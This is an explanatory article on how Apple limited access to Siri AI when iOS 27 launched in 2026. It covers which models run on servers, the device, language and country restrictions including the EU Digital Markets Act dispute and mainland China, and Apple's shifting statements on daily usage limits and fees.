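# How Apple limited access to Siri AI when iOS 27 launched

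## What Siri AI is and which parts of it run on servers

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. It is part of Apple Intelligence, the brand name for Apple's AI features. Apple announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, at WWDC, its annual conference for software developers, and released it to the public on September 14 alongside iOS 27, the new iPhone operating system. Installing iOS 27 did not by itself give an iPhone owner Siri AI, partly because some of the software runs on servers that Apple has to provide rather than on the customer's device.

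### What the new Siri can do

The old Siri mostly carried out short commands. Starting with iOS 15 in 2021, it could set timers and alarms, open apps, control music and change settings without an internet connection, according to the news site MacRumors. It still needed a connection for weather, messages and streamed content.

Siri AI is a conversational assistant. According to Apple's press release of June 8 (Apple, 2026), users can ask follow-up questions about almost any answer, and the assistant uses the web to find current information, such as when a musician is coming to town. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so a user can start a conversation on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone.

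The assistant can also search the user's own material, an ability Apple calls personal context. Apple's examples are finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. Siri AI can use what is on the screen too. For example, someone who gets a text about a potluck dinner can discuss what to bring with Siri AI, then have it add a recipe to the Notes app. Adding the recipe is what Apple calls an app action. Other app actions include drafting an email and editing and sharing a set of photos.

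Two other functions are relevant to server use because they involve images and longer text. A new Siri mode in the iPhone's camera app lets the user ask about whatever the camera is pointing at, such as the nutritional content of a plate of food. Siri AI can also draft text almost anywhere the user types, in the style the user normally uses with the recipient, so a person who usually sends a manager short bullet points will get short bullet points.

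### From a timer to a photo edit

Some Siri commands, such as setting a timer, have worked offline since iOS 15, when Apple moved all of Siri's speech processing onto the device. The phone turns the speech into text, recognizes the command and starts the timer in the Clock app without using a server.

Siri AI adds new components, but the ones needed to set a timer also run on the phone. The system orchestrator coordinates each request. It can use the Spotlight index, a searchable record of data from apps such as Mail, Calendar and Messages. It can also use the App Toolbox, which, according to MacRumors, identifies the app tools that might help with a request. Apple says the index and the toolbox run entirely on the device.

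Hackett (2026), in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*, reported in November that setting timers and creating calendar events would stay free and outside any usage limit. This is consistent with timers running on the phone, but it doesn't prove that every Siri AI timer does, since Apple could also exempt a server request that takes little compute. Still, sending timer requests to a server would be an odd engineering choice.

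Siri AI uses a server to help answer a long question. Suppose the user asks it to compare the flight times in three old emails with a conference program on the web, pick the best flight and draft a reply to a colleague. The phone can find the emails in its own index, but the answer requires reading several documents together and reasoning about them, which Apple built larger models in data centers to do. The phone sends the request and the relevant material to a server, then displays the response. If the answer depends on current information, Apple Intelligence can also search the web, according to Apple's privacy documentation.

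Photo editing is the clearest case of server work. Apple lists three photo tools among the features that rely on server-side models. Clean Up can remove a stranger from a holiday picture. Extend widens the frame and generates the missing scenery at the edges. Spatial Reframing shifts the apparent position of the camera after the photo was taken and fills in whatever the new angle exposes. Apple also lists Image Playground, its app for making pictures from a description. Apple (2026) stated in a second press release of June 8 that the app's new image model runs on Apple's server system.

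Users have little control over which requests go to the servers. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organization could allow Apple Intelligence only where it stays on the device. An Apple product manager replied that Apple offers no such control, though administrators can manage or turn off individual features. Users can see which requests the device has sent to the servers by checking the Apple Intelligence Report, a log in the privacy settings.

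### Whose models, and whose data centers

Five models do the work behind Apple Intelligence. Apple calls them its third generation of foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that many features share, and abbreviates the family name to AFM 3. Apple described them in a technical overview:

| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | The user's device | General language tasks; 3 billion parameters |
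| AFM 3 Core Advanced | The user's device, on the most capable hardware only | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation; 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most server-side language work |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning, and tasks in which the model uses other software tools |

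A model normally keeps its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in the device's working memory while it runs, but phones have little of it. AFM 3 Core Advanced instead keeps all its parameters in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loads only some of them into memory. Flash storage is too slow to swap parameters in and out for every word, so the model chooses a set of specialized components when it reads the request and changes them only occasionally while it answers. It uses between 1 and 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at any moment. Apple still limits the model to its better-equipped devices and sends the hardest work off the device.

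Apple's in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to Apple's 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of text prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7 percent. The margin was smaller for AFM 3 Core, an on-device model, which beat its predecessor by 45.6 percent to 23.3. Overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10 percent higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud. These are Apple's tests of its own products at an early stage. They compare each on-device model with an earlier on-device model, so they don't measure what a user would lose by staying off the servers.

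Apple built its Siri AI models with Google, using technology from Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) described Gemini's role more specifically, as part of the models' training. A Siri AI request therefore goes to an Apple model, on the device or on Private Cloud Compute, and not to Google's Gemini chatbot.

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, runs AI requests on servers under Apple's own privacy rules. The servers do not keep the data after processing a request. Apple's staff have no special access to a machine while it runs, and outside researchers can inspect the software. At first the system ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would now also run in Google's data centers, the first time Apple had extended it beyond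 its own. Google Cloud (2026) confirmed the arrangement.

Google supplies the data centers there, and NVIDIA supplies the graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. Apple keeps control of the software, because an Apple device will trust a server only if Apple has cryptographically approved the code on it. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system to guard against tampering on the way to the data center.

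### Why a server request is different for Apple

Setting a thousand timers on an iPhone adds almost nothing to Apple's costs, because the work runs on the customer's own chip and battery. A thousand photo edits do add to them, because each edit uses a server for a time, and Apple has to keep that server ready and powered or pay someone else to run it.

On July 30, during Tim Cook's final earnings call as Apple's chief executive, a Bank of America analyst asked him whether Siri AI would force Apple to invest more heavily in equipment (Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). Cook answered that Apple uses its own data centers and some third-party cloud, "and so there will be a mix." He said that Apple was already spending quite a bit more on AI and that Siri AI's effect on costs was still uncertain, but he gave no figure for it. He suggested that Apple might recover some of the money from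 heavy users who upgraded to a larger plan of iCloud+, its paid storage subscription. He told another analyst that the ability to run some requests on the device was "sort of a competitive weapon."

That remark makes sense at Apple's scale. The company counted more than two and a half billion active devices that summer. Only some of them can run Siri AI, but Apple doesn't need server capacity for the requests those devices handle themselves.

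Even a company that can afford more servers can run short of capacity if many people try a new feature in the same week. Apple's usage terms allow it to restrict use that "materially impacts service availability or other users." Its privacy rules probably make a sudden rush harder to absorb. Apple cannot rent whatever servers are available, because an iPhone will send data only to servers that meet the requirements of Private Cloud Compute.

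Because parts of Siri AI run on servers, owning a phone powerful enough for it does not guarantee unlimited use. Apple gave reliance on "powerful server models" as its reason for daily limits on image generation and some other features. It could instead have bought more capacity, charged everyone from the start, or accepted slower answers at busy times.

### The promise of 2024

Apple had also announced much of this before, which gave it a reason for caution that had little to do with servers. At WWDC in June 2024 it showed a Siri that understood personal context and could, for example, work out when a friend's flight would land. iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27's New Siri AI Features Arrive?* (2026) describes the delay that followed. Other Apple Intelligence features arrived with iOS 18.1, while reports put the new Siri in iOS 18.4, the following spring. It missed that date too. Journalists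 had never been able to try it or even see a staged demonstration, and insiders later described what Apple had shown as a barely functional prototype.

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action lawsuit on behalf of customers over the delay. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026), owners of eligible iPhones can file claims between September 21 and December 21, 2026, for an estimated $25 per phone, though the final amount may be higher or lower. At $25 each, the fund would cover at most ten million phones.

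The 2026 version was further along. Developers who cleared a waitlist could install it on the day of the announcement, and Apple released it to the public three months later.

Apple had used both waitlists and the "beta" label, which marks software as unfinished, before Siri AI. It had a waitlist for the first Apple Intelligence features in iOS 18. Shortly before the announcement, MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) pointed out that the original Siri, which came out in 2011, kept its beta label for two years. A beta label on Siri therefore did not indicate that a finished version would follow within months.

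Apple limited Siri AI to certain devices, languages and countries. Users had to opt in to a beta and join a waitlist, and Apple reserved the right to cap daily use and charge for use beyond the cap.

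## Which devices, languages and countries could get Siri AI

iOS 27 runs on iPhones as old as the iPhone 11, which Apple released in 2019. Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, from 2023. Many people could therefore install the update in September 2026 and still have the old Siri afterward. Others owned a new enough phone but used it in an unsupported language, or lived in the European Union or mainland China.

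### Compatible devices

Siri AI works only on devices that support Apple Intelligence. The table lists those devices as they appeared on Apple's support site in early November 2026, plus two home products that Apple advertises with Siri AI. The names in brackets are Apple's processors. Apple developed the A series for phones and the M series for Macs, and iPads use one or the other.

| Device | Models that qualify | Conditions |
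|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; all iPhone 16 models and later; iPhone Air; iPhone Duo | iOS 27 |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro or A20 Pro); any iPad with an M1 chip or later | iPadOS 27 |
| Mac | Any Mac with an M1 chip or later; MacBook Neo (A18 Pro) | macOS 27 |
| Vision Pro headset | All models | visionOS 27 |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later; Ultra 2 or later; SE 3 | watchOS 27 and a paired iPhone that qualifies; some features need the iPhone nearby |
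| HomePod mini speaker | HomePod mini 2 | Siri AI to come in a software update; setup with an iPhone or iPad |
| HomeView home display | HomeView | Apple advertises it with Siri AI |

In June, MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026) listed 12 iPhones that could run Siri AI. Apple has since released the iPhone 18 Pro, the 18 Pro Max and the iPhone Duo, bringing the total to 15. iOS 27 itself supports many more models, including every iPhone 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 and the iPhone SE from the second generation on, according to the Free Press Journal. That leaves 19 models that can run iOS 27 but not Siri AI.

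Those models are still widely used. TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices* cites an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Anurag Rana that more than half of iPhones do not support Apple Intelligence. The estimate presumably also counts some phones too old for iOS 27.

The requirements were easier to meet on a Mac. Macs with the M1 chip, which dates from 2020, qualify, so a six-year-old MacBook Air can run Siri AI while a three-year-old iPhone 15 cannot. According to HotHardware's *Will Your Apple Device Run Siri AI?*, the MacBook Neo, Apple's cheaper laptop, also qualifies, with a chip that Apple first used in the iPhone 16 Pro.

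An Apple Watch can get Siri AI only if it is paired with an iPhone that supports it. Someone who paired a new Apple Watch Ultra 4 with an iPhone 14 would not get Siri AI on either device.

The home devices came later. In July, iPhone in Canada's *Apple to Launch New Siri AI Smart Home Devices This Fall* (2026) relayed a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that a new HomePod mini and a new Apple TV would get the faster processors they needed to run Siri AI. Apple introduced the HomePod mini 2 with an S10 chip in October, according to MacRumors' *HomePod mini*. But in mid-November Apple was still advertising Siri AI on the speaker as "coming in a future software update."

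### Why the cut-off fell at the iPhone 15 Pro

Apple's support page lists models and chips but gives no technical reason for the cutoff. TechPP (2026) attributed it to the processor, reporting that the minimum is the A17 Pro in the iPhone 15 Pro. That rules out the A16 Bionic, which the standard iPhone 15 uses, and anything older. Gizbot also reported a memory requirement of at least 8 GB.

The list of supported devices matches memory size better than chip age. The M1 is two years older than the A16, yet every M1 device qualifies and no A16 phone does. M1 Macs and iPads have at least 8 GB of memory, while the iPhone 15, which uses the A16, has 6 GB.

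The extra 2 GB might matter because the phone's memory has to hold the 3 billion parameters of AFM 3 Core, the smaller of the two on-device models. At four bits per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model needs about 1.5 GB. That is a quarter of the memory in an iPhone 15, which also has to hold iOS, the app on the screen and the text the model is working on. On a phone with 8 GB, it is less than a fifth. These figures are only illustrative, because Apple may compress its model more or less than this.

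Apple could in principle have let older phones send everything to its servers. That would have meant rebuilding the parts of Siri AI that run on the device, including the index of the user's messages and mail. It would also have added the full workload of a very large number of phones to the servers. Apple may also have had a commercial motive, since the cut-off gives owners of older iPhones a reason to buy a new one. These explanations are not Apple's own.

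### Features that needed newer hardware still

Qualifying for Siri AI did not bring all of it. iPhone in Canada's *New AI Siri Compatible Devices* (2026) reported in June that Apple was keeping a few capabilities for its best-equipped hardware:

- its most powerful on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced
- expressive voices for Siri
- enhanced dictation

Among the phones on sale in June, only the iPhone 17 Pro models and the iPhone Air qualified for the expressive voices and better dictation. The standard iPhone 17 didn't, although Apple released it alongside the 17 Pro. Apple requires a Mac to have an M3 chip or better, an iPad to have an M4 or better, and both to have at least 12 GB of memory. An M3 MacBook Air with 8 GB, for example, runs Siri AI but doesn't get these two features.

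Apple's storage requirements divide devices in nearly the same way. Most devices need up to 8 GB of free space for Apple Intelligence. The iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models and later, and the iPads and Macs with the newer chips and at least 12 GB of memory need up to 14 GB. The larger model probably takes up most of the difference. Apple also puts the iPhone Duo and the M5 Vision Pro in the 14 GB group, which suggests that they run the larger model too.

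Users can adjust the pace and expressivity of the voices, but neither setting worked in the first test version of iOS 27, and Apple marked both "Coming Soon" in the second, according to MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 2*. PhoneArena reported that Apple tied the feature to the new iPhone 18 Pro when it presented the voices in September. However, that presentation was at the phone's launch event, and the June requirements had already included the iPhone 17 Pro and the iPhone Air.

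The older phones otherwise had the same access as newer ones. An iPhone 15 Pro can send harder requests to the same servers as a newer phone.

### Languages

Siri AI worked only in English when Apple released it on September 14. Apple Intelligence as a whole supports 16 languages, so a phone in Mexico or Japan could summarize email in the local language but not run Siri AI in that language.

At its iPhone event on September 9, Apple said Siri AI would add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. On October 26, Apple announced in its *Newsroom* that Siri AI was available in more languages and released iOS 27.2 with the new language support. These were presumably the five promised languages, since the date fits Apple's schedule.

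That leaves ten languages that Apple Intelligence supports but for which Apple had not scheduled Siri AI in October: Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Norwegian, Swedish, Turkish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. German and Italian are the most surprising omissions given the size of those markets, though most people who speak them live in the European Union, where Siri AI was not available on iPhones anyway.

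Users can't easily get around the rule, because Apple requires the device and Siri to be set to the same supported language. A German speaker in Zurich who was willing to talk to Siri in English would have to switch the whole iPhone to English, including the menus. Changing Siri's language can also make Apple Intelligence unavailable until the phone has downloaded the new language.

### The European Union

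Apple announced the European exclusion on June 8, the same day it announced Siri AI, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026). The DMA is the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest technology platforms from shutting out their competitors. Apple said it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones or iPads in the 27 member states when iOS 27 came out, and that it had no timeline for making it available there. Developers in the EU could not test their apps with it on those devices either.

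EU users could still use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro, probably because the law covers only services that the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has designated. Apple's designated services are iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser. These do not include the software on Macs, headsets and watches. The only reason EU users could not use Siri AI on an Apple Watch was that the watch needs an iPhone that has it.

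iPhone owners in the EU could still use the rest of Apple Intelligence, for example to extend a photo or make a picture in Image Playground.

The dispute concerns Article 6(7) of the law, which requires the maker of a designated operating system to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Siri AI can read a user's messages and take actions inside apps, so if Apple launched it on the iPhone, rival assistants would be entitled to equivalent access.

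Apple argued that this would be dangerous. It said regulators wanted it to let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing oversight. It pointed out that security researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple said it had designed a safer intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. It proposed launching Siri AI in the EU and then phasing in the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and all of the company's other proposals.

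The Commission answered the next day. "Absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Regnier said that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied. He said the Commission could not grant one, just as a police officer could not excuse a driver from the speed limit. The Commission later wrote in its *EU Citizens Q&A* that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market, and that rivals' access would be subject to the user's consent.

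Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same proposal, which Apple calls a gradual rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI at once and open up to competitors over a year and a half, so Siri AI would have had access that competitors lacked for some or all of that time. The Commission is right that the law does not ban Siri AI, but the law did attach a condition to launching it, which Apple says it could not meet safely by September.

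It is harder to say how much protection Apple may build in. A hijacked assistant would be dangerous whether it was Apple's or another company's. The law lets a company take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect its operating system, so Apple would not have to give access without safeguards. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether Trusted System Agent would pass that test, because Apple's statement describes it in a single sentence.

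In April 2026 the Commission proposed measures for Google that would let rival AI services on Android phones send an email from the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo with friends. The draft measures do not bind Apple, but they give some idea of what the Commission expects, because they concern the same article of the law and much the same abilities.

Talks continued over the summer. Tim Cook, then still Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call on June 30, while Siri AI was still blocked (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). By August 18, the Commission was promising to keep discussing a compliant solution, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026), which contrasted the Commission's written answer with Apple's version.

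The exclusion still appeared to be in force at the start of December. In late November, Apple was selling the HomePod mini 2 in Ireland with only "Siri," while elsewhere it advertised that the same speaker would get Siri AI later.

### Mainland China

The restriction went further in mainland China, where it covered all of Apple Intelligence. A device bought there can't use Apple Intelligence features at all. A device bought elsewhere loses them only if the user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account registered there. By that rule, an American visiting Shanghai with a US phone and account would keep them.

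Apple attributes the delay in China to regulatory requirements and has given no date. It has said that when Apple Intelligence arrives, customers will be able to activate "a core set" of features on devices they have already bought, but that it will hold back newer features while it works through those requirements. Siri AI is one of the newer features, so Chinese users may have to wait longer for it than for the core set.

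This depended on location, not language. Someone in Singapore can use Apple Intelligence in simplified Chinese, but would have to switch to one of Siri AI's supported languages to use Siri AI.

### Three owners

A standard iPhone 15 can install iOS 27 but can't run Siri AI, whatever the language or country. According to Engadget's *Only these iPhone models are getting the new Siri AI this fall*, the quickest way to check a phone is to look in Settings for a section called Apple Intelligence & Siri. The iPhone 15 doesn't have one. If its owner also has a Mac with an M1 chip, they can use Siri AI there, since a Mac doesn't need a compatible iPhone.

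An iPhone 15 Pro in the United States qualified for Siri AI if the phone and Siri were both set to English and the phone had enough free storage. Its owner could join the waitlist on September 14, but Siri AI would lack the expressive voices and enhanced dictation on that phone. An owner who used the phone in Spanish would probably have had to switch both settings to English or wait until October 26.

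The third owner lives in France and has an iPhone 17 Pro and a recent Mac. The iPhone is powerful enough for every Siri AI feature, including those the American's 15 Pro lacks, but it can't use any of them. The Mac can run Siri AI, though in September it had to be set to English. Apple scheduled French support for October. The owner can't continue a conversation from the Mac on the iPhone, which doesn't have the new Siri app.

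## Daily limits and paid access, as announced before the launch

Owners whose device, language and country qualified for Siri AI still did not know how much they could use it. In June, Apple announced daily limits on some of its AI features. On September 9, it said that Siri AI would also have limits and that users would have to pay for more access. Apple gave no figures before the launch on September 14, and its statements conflicted on whether the limits were already in force.

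### June 8: more access on "most" iCloud+ plans

Apple first mentioned limits on the day it announced Siri AI, in the last item of the availability notes in a press release. Apple wrote that some features, including image generation, "have daily usage limits." It promised "increased access" with "most iCloud+ subscription plans" and added that those plans also include Apple Intelligence support for compatible home cameras. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said almost the same thing in that day's keynote, according to iDrop News' *Will Apple Charge for Siri AI?*

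Apple named only image generation, so it was unclear whether Siri AI would have a limit too. Apple also did not announce a new charge. Axios (2026) reported that the new AI features would be free within the daily limits. Apple's wording implied that people who already paid for a large enough iCloud+ plan would get the higher limits as part of it. iDrop News also interpreted the higher limits as an extra benefit for iCloud customers, not a separate subscription.

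According to the headline of TechSpot's *Apple iOS 27 brings long-awaited Siri AI overhaul* (2026), Siri AI would have daily limits "unless you pay for iCloud+," which implies that subscribers would have unlimited access. Apple had promised them only more access.

It was also unclear which subscribers Apple meant. Apple sells iCloud+ plans with 50 GB, 200 GB, 2 TB, 6 TB and 12 TB of storage. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* suggested that only the cheapest plan, at $0.99 a month, might miss out. But Apple's sentence could also mean that only plans of 2 TB or more qualify. Apple said the plans with increased access include the home camera features, which it offers only on those three plans, and three of five is still "most." On that reading, a 200 GB subscriber would get no more AI use than a non-subscriber.

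### July 30: Cook's answer about costs

On the July earnings call, Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked what use of the public test version suggested about computing costs, and whether Apple could recover some of them through iCloud+. According to Snell's transcript, Tim Cook answered that it was early and that he didn't want to say Apple had "a complete plan for that." He expected some people to use Siri AI a lot, so there would be "some kind of upgrade possibilities on iCloud Plus." Those people could "buy up the stack," meaning move to a larger plan, and Apple would see how many did. Cook repeated the point later in the call, when Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked about spending on equipment.

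Using iCloud+ for this made commercial sense because it is easier to sell existing storage customers a larger plan than a new AI subscription. Apple had just reported record revenue from cloud services and more than 1.5 billion paid subscriptions.

Cook confirmed only that Apple would offer an upgrade. He didn't give a price, name a plan, or say how much use would be free or what would happen to heavy users who declined to upgrade. If the limits were daily, as Apple had announced in June, those users could presumably wait until the next day and continue for free. PhoneArena presented his remarks as confirmation that the iPhone's biggest new feature would probably not stay free forever, and others took him to have confirmed that heavy users would have to pay.

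PhoneArena said nobody knew what the cap would be or how much it would cost to exceed it. It also said the arrangement was not unusual, since Google and Samsung already offered a limited free version of Gemini and paid tiers.

Lovejoy (2026), in *Heavy Siri AI usage could cost more than we expected*, wrote that Cook's comment seemed "deliberately vague" and took it as a sign of higher prices. A simpler explanation, based on the transcript, is that Apple had not finished its plan, so Cook would have had to be vague whether the price later turned out high or low.

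The decision soon passed to John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive on September 1, and Apple made its more detailed statements under him. Ternus was also on the July call, but the analysts did not ask him about limits.

The most specific claim that summer came from Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. Commenting on Cook's remarks, he said the plan "isn't new" and dated from WWDC in June. He added that 2 TB iCloud+ plans have higher limits for Siri AI and Apple Intelligence features, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27*. Apple had not yet publicly mentioned the 2 TB plan or Siri AI in connection with limits, and MacRumors noted that the claim was unconfirmed.

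Gurman's remark fits the narrower reading of "most" plans, because 2 TB is also the minimum for the camera features. It doesn't prove that reading, since he did not say that smaller plans would get nothing extra. He also did not say how much higher the limits would be.

### September 9: Siri AI on the list, and a fee

Apple gave more detail on September 9, the day of its iPhone event and five days before the launch. At the event it only repeated that there would be limits, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms*. It then published a support article, in which Apple named these features as relying on server-side models and said it would limit them:

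- Siri AI
- photo editing tools, including Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing
- Image Playground
- the AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro models, when users call them from Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks
- other developers' apps that use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute

Siri AI was the most important addition to the features subject to limits. After the June announcement, a customer could reasonably have thought that the limits applied mainly to making pictures. Other developers' apps were also included, so a user might reach one of Apple's limits in an app Apple didn't make. Apple did not explain whether each app would have its own allowance or share one with the others.

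The list was not complete, since Apple wrote that the features "include but aren't limited to" those it named. For example, Apple's product page had the note "Usage limits may apply" beside Describe a Shortcut, a tool that builds an automation from a written description. The support article does not name that tool.

A user who reached a limit in one feature would lose that feature until the end of "a time out period," whose length Apple didn't give. Other features would keep working, so using up the allowance for Image Playground should not stop someone from talking to Siri AI. In separate usage terms, Apple added that a feature might continue with reduced functions instead of stopping. This could matter a lot for Siri AI, because parts of it run on the phone and Apple could leave those parts on at no cost. Apple did not say in September whether it would.

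According to the support article, the limits could vary by:

- feature
- request complexity
- system demand
- system policies
- other factors

If complexity counts toward the limit, Apple probably could not state it as a fixed number of requests. Comparing several long documents might use as much of the allowance as dozens of short questions. If the limit depends on system demand, a person's allowance could be smaller on a busy day than on a quiet one, and launch week was likely to be busy. "Other factors" could cover almost anything, and Apple did not define "system policies."

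Apple also wrote in the article that increased access "will be available for a fee." It gave no price and did not mention iCloud+ in that sentence. MacTech and MacRumors both connected the fee with the June promise, so Apple may have meant the price of an iCloud+ plan, in which case someone already paying for 2 TB would have had higher limits at no extra cost. But it could also have meant a separate charge, which that person might have had to pay on top of the plan. According to iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026), Apple had not explained how it would charge or how access would differ between plans.

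The article did include figures for home cameras. The AI features in Apple's Home app can describe what happened in a series of video clips, search the footage for events such as a package delivery, and pick out clips worth watching. Apple offers features of this kind for one camera on the 2 TB plan, up to two on the 6 TB plan and up to five on the 12 TB plan. A household would therefore need the 12 TB plan to use them on three cameras.

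These limits are based on the number of cameras, not on daily use of the features. Apple said they might change. They showed that Apple was willing to tie AI features to the size of a storage plan, though moving from 2 TB to 6 TB triples the storage and only doubles the number of cameras.

### Excessive and automated use

The usage terms also allow Apple to act against "unreasonable" use, regardless of the ordinary limits. This includes excessive, abusive, automated, fraudulent and illegal use. Apple may consider how much, how often and in what pattern someone uses a feature, how complex the requests are and how busy the system is. It can then slow or suspend the service or set additional limits. If someone violates the terms, Apple can end their access to Apple Intelligence features.

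Apple did not say how much use is excessive. In principle, it could restrict users who stay within the ordinary limits. It could also restrict those who pay for higher limits, since the terms make no exception for them.

The word "automated" is harder to interpret. Apple promotes Shortcuts as a way to automate tasks and lets users build its server-side models into their shortcuts. Someone could make a shortcut that sends the day's appointments to AFM 3 Cloud every morning and reads out a summary. This is automated use in the ordinary sense, but Apple can hardly have meant to forbid it. It more likely meant to stop programs that send thousands of requests or that use an Apple device as a free connection to a large AI model. Apple doesn't specify in the terms which automated uses are forbidden.

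Clauses like these are common in the terms of online services, and Apple needs some way to deal with abuse it can't predict. Apple also reserved the right to change the limits and the features they cover at any time, and to remove a feature without notice. Anyone who keeps using Apple Intelligence after the terms change accepts the new version. The September documents therefore did not guarantee any minimum amount of free use.

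### Whether the limits applied on launch day

Apple described the limits differently in different places:

| Where Apple wrote it | Limits | More access |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, June 8 | Some features "have daily usage limits" | "available with most iCloud+ subscription plans" |
| Footnote to an Apple Watch announcement, September 9 | Certain features "are subject to daily usage limits" | "available for a fee in the future" |
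| Support article, September 9 | "In the future, Apple will implement usage limits" | "available for a fee" |
| Usage terms, September 9 | Features "may be subject to usage limits" | Not mentioned |
| Release notes for iOS 27 | "Usage limits may apply" | Not mentioned |

The main conflict is between the two statements about limits from September 9. In the footnote, which MacTech quoted in full from an announcement about new Apple Watch health features, Apple described the limits as current and the fee as yet to come. In the support article, Apple described both as yet to come. The article also contradicted itself, because Apple began it by stating that some features "have usage limits."

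If the footnote was right, someone who got Siri AI on September 14 could have reached a limit that same afternoon. They could not have paid to continue, because Apple was not yet selling more access. The one possible exception was a subscriber whose iCloud+ plan already included the higher limits Apple had promised in June.

If the support article was right, Siri AI had no ordinary limits at launch, though Apple could still act against unreasonable use. Users would have had a free period of unknown length before the same features were capped. Someone who came to rely on Siri AI in September might have had to use it less, or pay for it, a few months later.

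The two statements may have conflicted less than they seemed to. "Subject to" can describe something already in force or something that might happen, as when a price is subject to change. Under the second meaning, Apple had the right to limit Siri AI from the first day and planned to do so later. The release notes, which 9to5Mac reproduced, also fit this reading.

The support article is the better guide to what Apple intended, because Apple wrote it to explain the limits, while the footnote was a disclaimer in an announcement about something else. The article proved right at least about the fee, since Apple said in November that paid increases would begin with the 27.3 release. That does not settle whether anyone reached a cap before then, which depends on what users experienced after the launch.

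The summary of AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) said the assistant would be "subject to use caps and fees" when it reached the public, although Apple had said the fee would come in the future. iClarified was more careful, reporting that Apple had not said when the limits would begin.

Apple called the limits "daily" in June and in the footnote but not in the support article, where the "time out period" could have been an hour or a day. It also wrote that the new features would start with "the 2027 software releases," meaning iOS 27 and the other version 27 systems, which came out in September 2026. A reader could easily have thought the features would arrive in 2027.

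### Criticism of the undisclosed limits

Many commenters on MacRumors' September 9 report were hostile. In the comment with the most votes, a reader wrote that Cook had taught Ternus about "squeezing out every nickel and dime possible." Another joked about asking Siri for directions home and being told to "pony up." A third predicted that Apple would make the free version "just annoying enough." In June, readers had already asked for an iCloud+ plan between 200 GB and 2 TB and complained that free storage had stayed at 5 GB for more than a decade.

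These comments are weak evidence of what customers in general thought. The most popular one had 20 votes, and people who comment on Apple news sites are not typical iPhone owners. The joke about directions assumed that Apple would charge for simple requests, which Apple hadn't said it would do.

The lack of numbers was a more serious problem, particularly for anyone deciding whether to buy a new phone. Apple (2026) named Siri AI alongside the camera and battery life when it introduced the iPhone 18 Pro on September 9, and the phone went on sale on September 18. A customer who wanted it mainly for Siri AI had to decide without knowing how much use was included or what extra use would cost. Apple's launch examples included things people might do several times a day, such as asking about what is on the screen (Apple, 2026), but Apple did not say whether such ordinary use would come close to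 a limit.

Apple said the limits were meant to provide "a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone." This is a plausible reason for limits, since server capacity can run short, and it explains why a limit might depend on system demand.

Reliability explains the fee less completely. A paying customer's request uses as much server time as anyone else's. A fee could still help keep the service reliable, because the money could help pay for more servers and the price would discourage some people from using more. But Cook had discussed the upgrades in July when asked about costs, so Apple clearly also planned to recover costs.

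Reliability doesn't explain why Apple withheld the numbers either, because Apple could have published a provisional limit, or a guaranteed minimum for every user, and kept the right to change it. One possible reason is that it didn't yet know what the limits should be. Until September 14, only developers and volunteer testers had used Siri AI, and their usage was a poor guide to the general public's. A low limit would have annoyed people needlessly if Apple had capacity to spare, and Apple might have had to withdraw a high one within weeks.

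## The opt-in beta and the waitlist, June to November 2026

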